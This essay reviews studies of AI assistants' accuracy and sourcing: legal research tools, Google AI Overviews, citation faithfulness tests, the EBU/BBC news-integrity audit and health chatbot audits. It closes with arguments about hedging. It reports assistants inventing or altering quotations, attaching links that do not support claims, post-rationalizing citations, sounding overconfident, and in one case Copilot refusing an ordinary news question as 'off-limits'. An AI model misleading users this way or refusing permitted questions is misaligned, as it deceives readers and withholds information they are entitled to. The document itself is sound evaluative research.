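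The researchers wrote or adapted 162 questions, took another 40 word for word from existing sets, and registered all 202 publicly before running the test. Of the 202, 80 were general legal questions, 70 had answers that depended on the place or time, 30 asked for simple facts and 22 contained a false premise. Three of the four tools tested search a legal database before answering. The fourth, GPT-4, had no access to outside documents.

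| | Accurate (correct and grounded) | Hallucinated | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% | about 18% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | about 25% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | under 23% | about 17% | over 60% |
| GPT-4 | not given here | 43% | not given here |

The GPT-4 figure comes from LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), which reproduces the study's chart. The approximate shares of accurate and incomplete responses were calculated by subtraction. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had similar hallucination rates, but Ask Practical Law AI achieved its rate mostly by leaving questions unanswered or claims uncited. According to LLRX, the figures should not be used to compare today's products because the tools date from May 2024.

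According to the 2024 preprint of *Hallucination-Free?*, LexisNexis advertised its tool Lexis+ AI by promising that "all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". The promise covered only whether the cited cases exist. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by another judge. They point out that a tool could keep such a promise by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question.

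A source can also support a claim that is no longer true. Lexis+ AI once stated an abortion standard that the Supreme Court had overruled, relying on a real case that described the old standard. Magesh and colleagues judged groundedness only for correct responses and put all false responses in one category, so their results don't show how often this happened.

Legal experts can check only a limited number of answers by hand, so *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested whether language models could do the checking. Its benchmark, PARCEL, uses 85 decisions of the New York Court of Appeals and contains 3,396 short claims of the kind that lawyers put in parentheses after a citation. The corresponding decision supports a quarter of the claims, contradicts half and lacks the information to settle the rest. Seven models received each claim with the full decision and had to label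 the claim "supported", "refuted" or "not found".

The models' accuracy ranged from 81% to 97%. On average, they accepted 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted as supported, but 15.4% of the claims that it did not settle. They would therefore probably reject claim 4 of the Elmford answer, where the page gives a different amount, more often than claim 3, where the page does not mention cracks. Accuracy was lowest, at 72% on average, for claims that referred to a plausible precedent absent from the decision. Llama 3.3 70B judged only 24% of these correctly. Gemini 3 Flash did best overall, but it may have had an advantage because it had extracted the example claims and apparently written the test claims.

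Some of the models' errors are debatable. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision gave only the number of the traffic law, and most models used outside knowledge of that law to mark the claim as supported. Demir and Canbaz count this as a failure because the words are not in the decision. A lawyer might reasonably argue that citing the law implies what the offence was. But a model that uses outside knowledge this way would also accept claim 3 if it had information about the cracks from elsewhere, so a checker needs a clear rule on how much outside knowledge it may use.

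### Google's AI Overviews

At the request of the *New York Times*, the AI startup Oumi measured correctness and support in Google's AI Overviews. It ran the 4,326 SimpleQA questions as Google searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 produced the overviews, and again in February 2026, after Google moved to Gemini 3. The Miami Herald reprinted the *Times* report as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026).

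Oumi's program opened each search in a browser, took a screenshot of the overview, converted it to text and collected the cited passages. GPT-5 compared the overview with SimpleQA's answer. Oumi's HallOumi++ model judged whether the cited passages supported each claim. Oumi calls any unsupported claim a hallucination, even if it is true.

The first two rows below are the published results, and the others follow from them.

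| | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 91% |
| Ungrounded, among correct answers | 37% | 56% |
| Correct and fully supported | 0.85 × 0.63 = 54% | 0.91 × 0.44 = 40% |
| Correct but ungrounded | 31% | 51% |
| Incorrect | 15% | 9% |

Gemini 3 ranks first on correctness, so someone who believed every overview would have been better off with it. But someone who accepted only what the cited passages confirmed would have been better off with Gemini 2, which ranks first when answers must be both correct and fully supported. Oumi reports that 39% of Gemini 3 overviews met both conditions, which matches the calculation apart from rounding.

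Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for, and its spokesperson Ned Adriance told the newspaper that the study "has serious holes." Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, its own corrected selection of about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about 3% of each other on the two versions. This addresses the objection about wrong answers fairly well, but not the one about typical searches, because both versions contain the same kind of obscure question.

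Google's second objection limits what the results show about everyday use. For instance, the report's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour applies the 9% error rate to more than 5 trillion searches a year. This assumes every search produces an overview and is as hard as a SimpleQA question. The objection does less to explain the fall in support, because both rounds used the same questions.

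Oumi's method probably makes support look worse than it would to a reader who read whole pages. Many of Google's citations link to a particular passage on a page, and Oumi judged support from those passages with the page title and address. If another paragraph on the same page confirmed a claim, the claim would still count as unsupported. Oumi chose this method because it could not see what text Gemini had received. It also left out any overview with a citation that did not lead to a passage it could find.

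GPT-5 checked the correctness of only the answer to the question, while HallOumi++ checked whether every claim in the overview was supported. If someone had asked when the Elmford Bridge closed, the Elmford answer would count as correct despite the wrong repair bill, and also as ungrounded. The 91% of overviews counted as correct may therefore include some with factual errors outside the answer itself.

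Longer answers are also more likely to fail when every claim must be supported. Oumi found that the cited sources supported 67% of the claims in Gemini 3's overviews. If each claim independently had a 67% chance of support, an overview with two claims would be fully supported 45% of the time, and one with six claims 9% of the time. Oumi does not give the average length of the overviews, so part of the rise from 37% to 56% might be because Gemini 3's overviews are longer.

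The human check on the automated judges was small, covering HallOumi++'s judgements on 25 accurate overviews. It found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. Oumi had not released HallOumi++, so outsiders could not repeat the test with the same judge. Oumi also gains from the finding that overviews need checking, because it sells a platform for building models like HallOumi++ and promotes it in its account of the study. The fall in support may still be real, but an independent team with human annotators should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on the exact figures.

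Citations can fail in several ways. Google answered that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened in 1986. One of the answer's three links led to a Facebook post without the date, one to a travel blog with inexact information and one to a Wikipedia page that gave both years. In another case, Google linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's list of members, which includes the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, but stated that there was no record of his induction.

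A cited source can fully support a false claim. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post in which he won a made-up hot dog eating contest for journalists. A day later, Google ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited the contest. A test of support would pass that claim because the source states it.

### Whether the model used the source

A citation can be correct even if the model never relied on the source. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the source was among the documents the model received, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Suppose a model draws on its training to write that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then finds a document that agrees and cites it. The citation is correct but not faithful. Wallat and colleagues call this process post-rationalization, and it can also produce wrong citations, as when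 the model cites a document about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin". Some systems write the whole answer before searching for sources, so none of their citations can be faithful.

The finished answer looks the same either way, so researchers have to change the documents and watch what happens. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, used a test that Wallat and colleagues had developed:

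1. The model answers a question from five passages and ends each sentence with one citation.
2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from a sentence and add them to a passage that the sentence did not cite.
3. The model answers again, and the researchers check whether the sentence now cites the altered passage.

Khan and Bhuyan kept the original source available throughout their test. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

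Khan and Bhuyan ran the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The citation moved in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. They describe the Wikipedia result as roughly one citation in seven, but the combined figure is 145 out of 1,123, or about one in eight.

Khan and Bhuyan also added a control, which shows how easily such a test can mislead. In one version, they planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The new answer cited that passage somewhere in 79% to 90% of cases. Without the planted words the rate was 100%, because they had chosen passages that the answer already cited. Without this control, the 79% to 90% rate would have looked like widespread post-rationalization. Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, but they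 had no such control and used a much larger model, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable.

Even with the control, the test measures only whether a few matching words can move a citation, which is narrower than whether the model used the source. The planted words also change what the passage means. A text about the Joker that ends with "Heath Ledger plays the" comes close to stating the claim, so the model has some reason to cite it. A citation that stays in place may still be a post-rationalization, because a model that answered from memory could keep choosing the best passage. So although this change could move one in eight citations, the share of cited sources that the model didn't use could be higher or lower.

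Training a model to find correct answers did not clearly improve its citations. Khan and Bhuyan compared the Qwen model with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by rewarding correct final answers. Two cited about as well as the original model, and the third did slightly worse. The experiment could detect only differences of about 7 percentage points or more, so it can't rule out a smaller effect. The agents could not run their own searches during the test, so all the models had the same evidence, but the test did not measure much of what the agents had learned in training.

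If a cited source supports the claim, it is debatable how much it matters whether the model used that source to write its answer. People often remember a fact and look up a reference for it later, and a reader who checks the reference loses nothing. Wallat and colleagues reply that in law and medicine the documents can be too complex for readers to check easily, so readers need to know that the model worked from them.

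Whether a model used the source it cites also matters when the source changes. If the page behind claim 4 had once given £4 million, a model could have learned that figure in training and linked to the page without reading it again. The citation would have been correct until the council raised its estimate to £14 million. After that, the model would have kept citing the page for the old figure unless it reread the page.

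## How framing and formatting mislead, and how they are judged

Claims 5 and 6 of the Elmford answer passed or failed the earlier tests depending on how strictly the evaluator read a quotation and a forecast. Newsrooms have fairly settled rules for both. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to judge four AI assistants by such rules, using answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) gives the results, and its companion guide, *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), sorts the faults that journalists found into 38 types.

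### What readers take each convention to mean

Some of the journalists needed several hours to check a single answer. Ordinary readers won't do that, so they have to rely on what they can see. The table lists seven conventions, each with an answer from the EBU study that broke it.

| Convention | What a reader takes it to mean | An answer that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | The speaker used these exact words | ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau on a "stupid trade war". He had said: "It's a very stupid thing to do" |
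| A link after a sentence | This page says so | ChatGPT linked the election of Pope Francis to a Wikipedia page about Yle, the Finnish broadcaster |
| A long source list | The research was wide | Perplexity put 19 links under an answer about an earthquake in Myanmar and referred to three of them |
| "According to" a publisher | The publisher reported this | Gemini explained the Los Angeles fires "according to CBC News" and gave five links, none to CBC |
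| A heading | The text below is what the heading names | Perplexity put one altered and one invented quotation under "Key Quotes" |
| News-article layout | Somebody reported and edited this | ChatGPT and Gemini wrote what looked like polished articles, with claims that journalists couldn't trace |
| Flat assertion | The writer knows this | ChatGPT declared Marine Le Pen's situation "a turning point in French politics" |

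Readers expect the words inside quotation marks to be exact, so a misquotation is easy to prove. When the BBC asked Perplexity why Birmingham's refuse collectors had gone on strike, the answer contained three faulty quotations. Two of them, attributed to the Unite union and the city council, were not in the cited pages, and the BBC could not find them anywhere else. The third altered a quotation from Sharon Graham, Unite's general secretary. The BBC had reported her as saying that members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". In Perplexity's version they "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". This gets the sum right and roughly preserves her point, so it would have been a tolerable paraphrase, but the quotation marks present its bureaucratic wording as Graham's own.

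Other alterations change the meaning. The European Parliament had said that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation". Perplexity quoted it as finding that they "remain unmet", which is a judgement about Türkiye rather than the rules. ChatGPT once quoted Ukraine's economy minister correctly but attributed the remark to President Zelensky. NPR, the American radio network, complained that Perplexity had copied a source word for word without quotation marks, and thought this could count as plagiarism.

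Trudeau's case is less clear. Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, and Radio-Canada's evaluator thought this half of the misquotation probably came from them.

Yle's journalists call links that only look like evidence "ceremonial citations". Measuring citation recall and precision would catch most of them, but might miss a link that Gemini gave for a statement about Greenland, which led to a shared conversation with Gemini. That page could well contain the claim and so pass a test of support, but it would only show that Gemini had made the same claim in another conversation.

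A long list of links is harder to judge than a single link. When VRT, the Flemish broadcaster, asked Perplexity about the Gulf of America, the answer came with nine links but referred to only three of them. The nine included articles about first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak in 2012. Readers who open the mumps article will see that it isn't evidence, but the length of the list makes an impression before they open any link. An answer can also draw on a page without referring to it, so the 16 unmentioned links on Myanmar don't prove that Perplexity ignored those pages. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, reports that the think tank IPPR left out links at the bottom of answers when it counted citations, because they may not have fed into the answer. Labelling such lists "Search results" instead of "Sources" would remove much of the problem.

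Even links that an answer does use can make its sourcing look broader than it is. Gemini's answer to a BBC question about bird flu listed eleven symptoms, each with a link, and cited 20 sources in total. Most of the symptom links led to different pages on one American health agency's website, and one of those pages covered all the main symptoms.

An answer can use "according to" to name a source without linking to it, and Gemini used the phrase constantly. Journalists found incorrect or unverifiable sourcing claims in 54% of its answers, and in at most 4% of any other assistant's. Gemini credited VRT with the view that the AI revolution would not have happened without Nvidia, but VRT had been quoting an economist. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, yet concluded that, according to the site, he had not.

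Headings can mislead without containing a claim that anyone would extract and check. RTP, the Portuguese broadcaster, asked Gemini why NASA astronauts were stuck in space. Two had recently spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days, after their spacecraft malfunctioned. Gemini replied that no astronauts were currently stranded, which was true by then, and called the idea a misconception. It then listed science fiction films and misinformation under the heading "Possible Reasons for Your Confusion", which wrongly implied that the user was confused.

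Layout in general implies something much less specific. The Georgian broadcaster GPB complained that some answers imitate "journalistic authority – without journalistic rigor". A news article normally implies that a reporter asked questions and an editor checked the text. But headings and bullet points also make a text easier to read, and several broadcasters praised ChatGPT and Perplexity for using them. It seems fairer to object to specific signals, such as "Key Quotes", than to tidy formatting in general.

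### Framing

An answer can follow all of these conventions and still leave a false impression through its wording or selection. Dropping a few words of attribution often turns an opinion into a statement of fact. Copilot's answer to Radio-Canada included the claim that the United States was imposing tariffs equivalent to those of its trading partners. This was the White House's explanation, which several economists had disputed. The sentence would have been true if it had begun with "the White House says". Copilot's answer to Czech Radio included the claim that NATO membership offers "the best security guarantees in modern history", which was a politician's view in an interview. An evaluator who checks claims one by one could mark the tariff sentence false, but would have trouble with the NATO sentence because it can't be checked against a reference work.

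Answers can also attribute opinions to the wrong source. Gemini wrote of "critics, including SVT" when it described objections to Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary, but SVT, the Swedish broadcaster, had only reported the critics' views.

Added judgement, which the EBU calls editorialization, means words that imply a point of view absent from the source. ChatGPT said Trump had used "simplistic, even flawed" methods to set tariffs and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. Other complaints depend more on newsroom rules. The Dutch broadcaster NOS objected to "positive steps" in an answer about climate change because some people consider the measures inadequate or harmful, though few readers would learn anything false about the climate from that phrase. The journalists rated added judgement only where a reader might attribute it to their own organisation, so this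 criterion measures harm to broadcasters at least as much as to readers.

Missing context can do more harm. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 "analyzed" extreme weather events in 2024. According to the source, researchers had recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29, of which climate change had intensified 25. The answer suggests a share of 11%, but the source gives 86%. Both numbers in the answer appear in the source, so a checker who only looked them up would miss the error.

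Health advice can mislead by leaving out a warning, even when every sentence might be correct for most people who ask. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial, describes a study in which chatbots left emergency precautions out of answers related to miscarriage and, without considering the patient's history, suggested that heartburn was probably harmless.

Overgeneralisation extends a claim beyond what its source supports. ChatGPT told the BBC that there had been only seven cases of bird flu in "the UK and Europe", when seven was the figure for the UK alone. Perplexity stated that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but Czech law does not regulate it. The EBU toolkit classes overgeneralisation as an accuracy problem, which is sensible because both claims are false. It becomes a framing problem when the wording leaves the scope open, as in a summary that reports "bird flu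 cases remain rare" without naming a country.

The EBU also suspects that assistants adjust their framing to the person asking. Trump was mainly targeting Canada and Mexico in ChatGPT's answer to Radio-Canada's question about a trade war, while the main target was the European Union in Perplexity's answer to VRT in Belgium. Because the answers came from different products, we can't tell whether the question or the product caused the difference without putting both questions to the same assistant.

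### What the journalists counted

The study used 30 core questions based on what people search for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries put them to the free versions of the four assistants in 14 languages. Then 271 journalists, who did not know which assistant wrote each answer, rated 2,709 answers on five criteria: accuracy (including the accuracy of quotations), sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, added judgement, and context. For each criterion they chose between no issues, some issues, significant issues and "don't know". An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

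Overall, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had at least one issue of any size. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. Opinion presented as fact and added judgement were each a significant problem in 6% of answers. The table shows the share of each assistant's answers with significant issues. Most of the figures can be calculated from the counts in the report's appendix.

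| | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| General accuracy | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Quotations, among answers with any | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% |
| Context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% |
| Opinion as fact | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Added judgement, among answers using the broadcaster's content | 4% | 3% | 11% | 7% |

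Of the four assistants, Gemini had the worst sourcing but the fewest significant errors of general accuracy. Counting faulty quotations as accuracy errors puts all four between 18% and 22%, but Gemini's rate of significant sourcing issues is still at least three times that of any other assistant. Gemini had 483 answers with significant sourcing issues and 94 with significant issues of general accuracy, so at least 389 of its 675 answers, or 58%, had significant sourcing issues without significant issues of general accuracy.

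That 58% depends partly on what counts as a sourcing issue. The EBU includes answers with no direct link, and 42% of Gemini's answers had none. Magesh and colleagues would have classed a correct answer without a link as "incomplete", separate from one with a false citation. About 30% of Gemini's answers had links but still had significant sourcing issues, which is about half of its answers with links. Excluding answers without links therefore narrows the gap between Gemini and the others but does not close it.

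Copilot did best on quotations and worst on context. SVT's journalists thought it probably lacked context because its answers were the shortest of the four. Short answers also leave few chances to misquote anyone.

Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, the study found significant errors with the quotations in 12% and lesser issues in another 28%. About four in ten of these answers therefore had some fault in words that readers would take to be exact.

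### Tone, layout and other limits of the study

The journalists often complained about the answers' confident tone. One BBC evaluator wanted Gemini to say simply "we don't know" and said it instead tried "to fill the gap with explanation". Deutsche Welle's team found the answers convincing on first reading and noticed the errors only when they looked more closely. The EBU report has a section on the problem, but none of the study's five criteria covers confident tone or authoritative layout, so it has no rate for either. The toolkit lists "over-confident tone" as a type of failure but gives no count, and it has no type for layout.

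The assistants refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. This is the closest available figure for their confidence, but it is weak evidence because assistants can express doubt while still answering, or refuse for reasons other than doubt. Copilot, for example, called a question about a Norwegian abuse case "off-limits", although the case was one of the biggest news stories in the country.

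Tone would also be harder to rate than a quotation, because the rater has to know how strong the evidence is before deciding that a sentence sounds too certain. In one case from the study, Gemini reported only that the US Geological Survey had estimated that the death toll from the Myanmar earthquake "could exceed 10,000". The agency's model had given a 35% probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died, and the Spanish broadcaster RTVE could object because it knew that figure. RTVE filed the complaint under context, and other complaints about unwarranted certainty may have been filed there too.

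The raters had a stake in the result. Public broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, and the EBU and its members are pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity, according to an EBU press release (2025). However, the study hid the assistants' names, and staff at each broadcaster checked that every significant issue had clear evidence behind it. That check could remove false alarms but was less likely to find problems that the first journalist had missed. Outsiders can verify most of the published examples because they show the answer beside the source.

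A bigger worry is how much the broadcasters' ratings differed. The overall figure of 45% of answers with a significant issue is an average of results that ranged from 26% at one organisation to 67% at another. For significant accuracy issues, the range was 8% to 40%. Each organisation rated only about 120 answers, but in a sample of that size chance would usually move a result of 45% by no more than 9 points either way. Either the assistants are much worse in some languages or some newsrooms are much stricter, and the study was not designed to find out which. The report gives no figure for how often two journalists gave the same answer the same rating.

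The prompts may have caused some of the faults found in the test. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use CBC News sources where possible". The EBU suggests that this may be why Gemini kept writing "according to CBC News" without a matching link. The same kind of instruction could explain why Perplexity padded an answer for VRT with irrelevant VRT articles. Someone who asks the same question without naming a broadcaster might see fewer false attributions. The instruction doesn't excuse them, though, because an assistant can report that it found nothing suitable. Several broadcasters also lifted their usual blocks on AI systems for the test, so the assistants had better access to those sites than they normally would.

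The tested models are now old. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, and the EBU noted in its report that some had already changed by publication. The BBC's results give some idea of how fast the products change. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later, and opinion presented as fact fell from 12% to 3%. But ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy, and Gemini's sourcing stayed about as bad. The two rounds also used somewhat different questions and product versions.

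The EBU wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 figures. A Polish readership research organisation has repeated the study, and Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, describes its results as close to those from other countries. Because the assistants keep changing, this similarity is a better reason to trust the types of failure than the exact rates.

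### Confident answers about health

Tone comes up again in an audit of health answers. In *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, Tiller and colleagues (2026) put 50 questions to each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) in February 2025. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, all subjects that attract misinformation. Two experts rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026). Answers on vaccines and cancer were the best, and those on nutrition were the worst.

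Tiller and colleagues found that the chatbots "consistently expressed" their answers with confidence and certainty. The chatbots refused only two of 250 questions, and both refusals came from Meta AI. If nearly all the answers were confident and half were problematic, a reader could not have used the tone to tell good answers from bad.

The researchers also asked the chatbots for scientific references. The form of a reference list (authors, title, journal, year) strongly suggests that somebody has seen the article. The median reference list was 40% complete, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate one.

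The 49.6% is a poor guide to ordinary health questions because of the subjects chosen, and the models are from early 2025. Newer models have done better in at least one narrow test. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* examined 44 answers about a wrist injury and found an inaccurate or misleading statement in eight, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity made none, and no answer gave potentially harmful advice. But the test covered only one injury, and there is probably less misinformation about it than about nutrition.

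References have been slower to improve. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 consistently gave references for their answers about rosacea, a skin condition. The share of made-up references ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. Its answers would have looked the least well researched to a reader who didn't check the references.

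### Claims 5 and 6 by the journalists' rules

The EBU toolkit requires a quotation to contain the speaker's exact words in the same order. Claim 5 fails this requirement and counts as an "altered quote", which means that somebody did say something but not in those words. It is not a "fabricated quote", because the engineer did compare the two costs and the claim names the right speaker.

How serious the fault is depends on the scale. Replacement is the cheaper option in both versions of the engineer's sentence, so the change wouldn't affect anyone's decision, and most journalists would probably choose "some issues". The answer would then count among the 40% with a faulty quotation but not among the 12%. A stricter journalist could point out that anyone who copies the sentence into an article will misquote a named person, which is why newsrooms don't allow quotation marks around even a good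 paraphrase.

Claim 6 fits several types. It states the council's hope as fact, much as Copilot did with the White House's account of its tariffs. The toolkit calls this a failure to signpost opinion, although a hope about a date is only loosely an opinion. "Source does not contain or support claim" fits better, as does "over-confident tone", which covers wording that misleads readers about how certain something is. Added judgement fits badly, since saying the bridge "will" reopen expresses no view on whether it should.

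In the study, claim 6 would have counted under sourcing, and also under opinion or context if the journalist chose to record it there, but its tone would not have counted under any category. The answer would still be part of the 45%, because a repair bill that is £10 million too low is a significant error by itself. If the assistant corrected that figure and replaced the bad links on claims 1, 3 and 4, the rating would depend on whether "It will reopen in 2027" could materially mislead someone. It could mislead a shopkeeper who is deciding whether to renew a lease beside the bridge.

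## The argument that harm depends on presentation

If a shopkeeper beside the Elmford Bridge believes that "it will reopen in 2027", she might renew her lease and lose money. If the answer had read "the council hopes to reopen it in 2027", she might have phoned the council first. The general argument has three premises:

1. A false statement does much of its harm because people believe it or act on it.
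2. Presentation affects whether readers believe a statement or check it.
3. A developer can change how a model presents a claim without changing the claim.

If these are right, two answers that contain the same falsehood can do different amounts of harm. A true answer can also mislead readers about its basis, as claim 3 does when its link suggests that a page confirms the cracks.

### Who makes the argument

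*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) made an early version of the argument while proposing standards for AI systems. Evans and colleagues thought that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would probably make several false statements in any long conversation, but that these typically did little harm, partly because most people knew not to trust it. They also thought a system could make a possible falsehood much less severe by noting its uncertainty. But a statement that is more likely true than false could still be unacceptable in some contexts if its wording suggests far more confidence than it deserves.

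Evans and colleagues would like AI systems to be "broadly truthful", which includes not misleading people with true statements and being open about the limits of their knowledge. But they consider this too vague to enforce, so they propose a narrower rule against "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that an AI system of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. They also reject a rule based on harm, because it would require tracing the effects of each statement. So one can accept that harm depends on presentation and still doubt that regulators should try to measure the harm.

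Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater take a related view in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. A Language Log post about the paper, with the same title, quotes Frankfurt's remark that bullshit "need not be false", because it misrepresents what the speaker is trying to do. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT's text looks like an attempt to convey facts, although the program has no concern for them. They therefore count its correct answers as bullshit too.

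That supports the idea that a true answer can mislead about its basis, but it doesn't help anyone compare answers, because claims 2 and 4 of the Elmford answer would both be bullshit even though claim 2 is true and has a good link. Models also seem to have some information about which of their answers are right. Yona and colleagues reviewed studies that used a model's confidence to separate its correct answers from its wrong ones. The studies report AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer has a higher confidence score than a random wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the results were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could reply that a confidence score isn't a concern for truth. That seems fair, but a developer could still use the score to decide how firmly to word an answer.

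DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, also starts from Frankfurt but blames the stage of training in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer, which tends to be confident and complete. DeVilling imagines a model that reports 70% confidence on 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but if every reply reads "The answer is X", a reader who trusts them all will be wrong 15 times. DeVilling would have the model state an answer flatly above 90% confidence, add a qualifier between 60% and 80%, and begin with its doubt below 60%, though it would still get the same 35 questions right. DeVilling goes too far in claiming that truth has no influence on this kind of training, since the people comparing answers will notice some of the errors, but the trivia example doesn't depend on that claim.

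### What hedging gains and costs

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are false. Suppose also that readers believe 80% of plain answers and 40% of hedged ones, and can't otherwise tell true from false. The percentages in the table are shares of all 1,000 answers.

| | False answers that readers believe | True answers that readers disbelieve |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80 (8%) | 180 (18%) |
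| Hedge everything | 40 (4%) | 540 (54%) |
| Hedge 170 answers at random | 73 (7.3%) | 241 (24.1%) |
| Hedge 80 false and 90 true answers | 48 (4.8%) | 216 (21.6%) |

In the last row, the model hedges 80% of its false answers and 10% of its true ones. Readers believe 40% of the 80 hedged false answers and 80% of the 20 unhedged ones, for a total of 32 + 16 = 48. They disbelieve 60% of the 90 hedged true answers and 20% of the 810 unhedged ones, for a total of 54 + 162 = 216.

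Hedging everything halves the number of false beliefs but triples the number of disbelieved truths. Evans and colleagues describe the same problem, that people who can't tell truths from falsehoods can disbelieve the falsehoods only by disbelieving truths as well. The last two rows contain the same number of hedges, so they differ only because of which answers the model hedges. Hedges that track error lead to fewer false beliefs and fewer disbelieved truths than hedges placed at random.

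Whether even well-placed hedges are worthwhile depends on how harmful a false belief is compared with a disbelieved truth. Compared with no hedges, the hedging in the last row prevents 32 false beliefs and adds 36 disbelieved truths, so it helps only if a false belief does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a disbelieved truth. Hedging everything prevents 40 false beliefs and adds 360 disbelieved truths, so it helps only if a false belief does more than nine times as much harm.

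The example also makes an optimistic assumption about how well a model can spot its own errors. Hedging 80% of false answers but only 10% of true ones would normally require an AUROC of at least 0.85, the top of the range in Yona and colleagues' review. One study they cite found an average of 0.79. If the confidence scores of true and false answers followed two bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUROC of 0.79 that hedged 10% of its true answers would hedge only about 44% of its false ones. Readers would then believe 62 falsehoods instead of 48.

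Readers also would not keep believing exactly 40% of hedged answers. Evans and colleagues worry that an AI system might surround every statement with caveats that people ignore, as they ignore terms of service. If belief in hedged answers rose back to 80%, hedging everything would achieve nothing. But in the last row of the table, 47% of the hedged answers are false, so readers would have good reason to keep heeding the hedges.

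The model could instead withhold doubtful answers, but it would then withhold many correct ones too. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%. With hedges, readers would still have those answers. But hedging can't help with errors the model is confident about. Yona and colleagues call these "honest mistakes" and think that only better knowledge can fix them.

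### Falsity as the root fault

An obvious objection is that "repairs will cost £4 million" is harmful because the figure is wrong, and the repairs will cost £14 million. Correcting the figure removes the harm, while a hedge only reduces it. Hedges can also make bad claims look respectable. Under Evans and colleagues' proposal, an AI system could say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it added that almost every scientist disagrees. Evans and colleagues concede that such wording might not protect some users from skilled deception.

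The objection is right that correcting the figure should come first when a developer can do it. But some errors will remain, and there is no correct answer to give yet for the reopening date. Yona and colleagues also see honest hedging as a complement to better knowledge and want developers to keep working on both.

Reducing errors can also make readers more trusting, so that each remaining error does more damage. If 20% of a model's answers are false and readers believe 40% of all its answers, they believe falsehoods in 8% of cases. If the model improves until only 10% of its answers are false, but readers come to believe 80% of all its answers, the figure is still 8%. However, the share of answers that are both true and believed rises from 32% to 72% in this example, which makes it hard to accept the stronger claim in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) that greater accuracy only makes a model's output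 more plausible.

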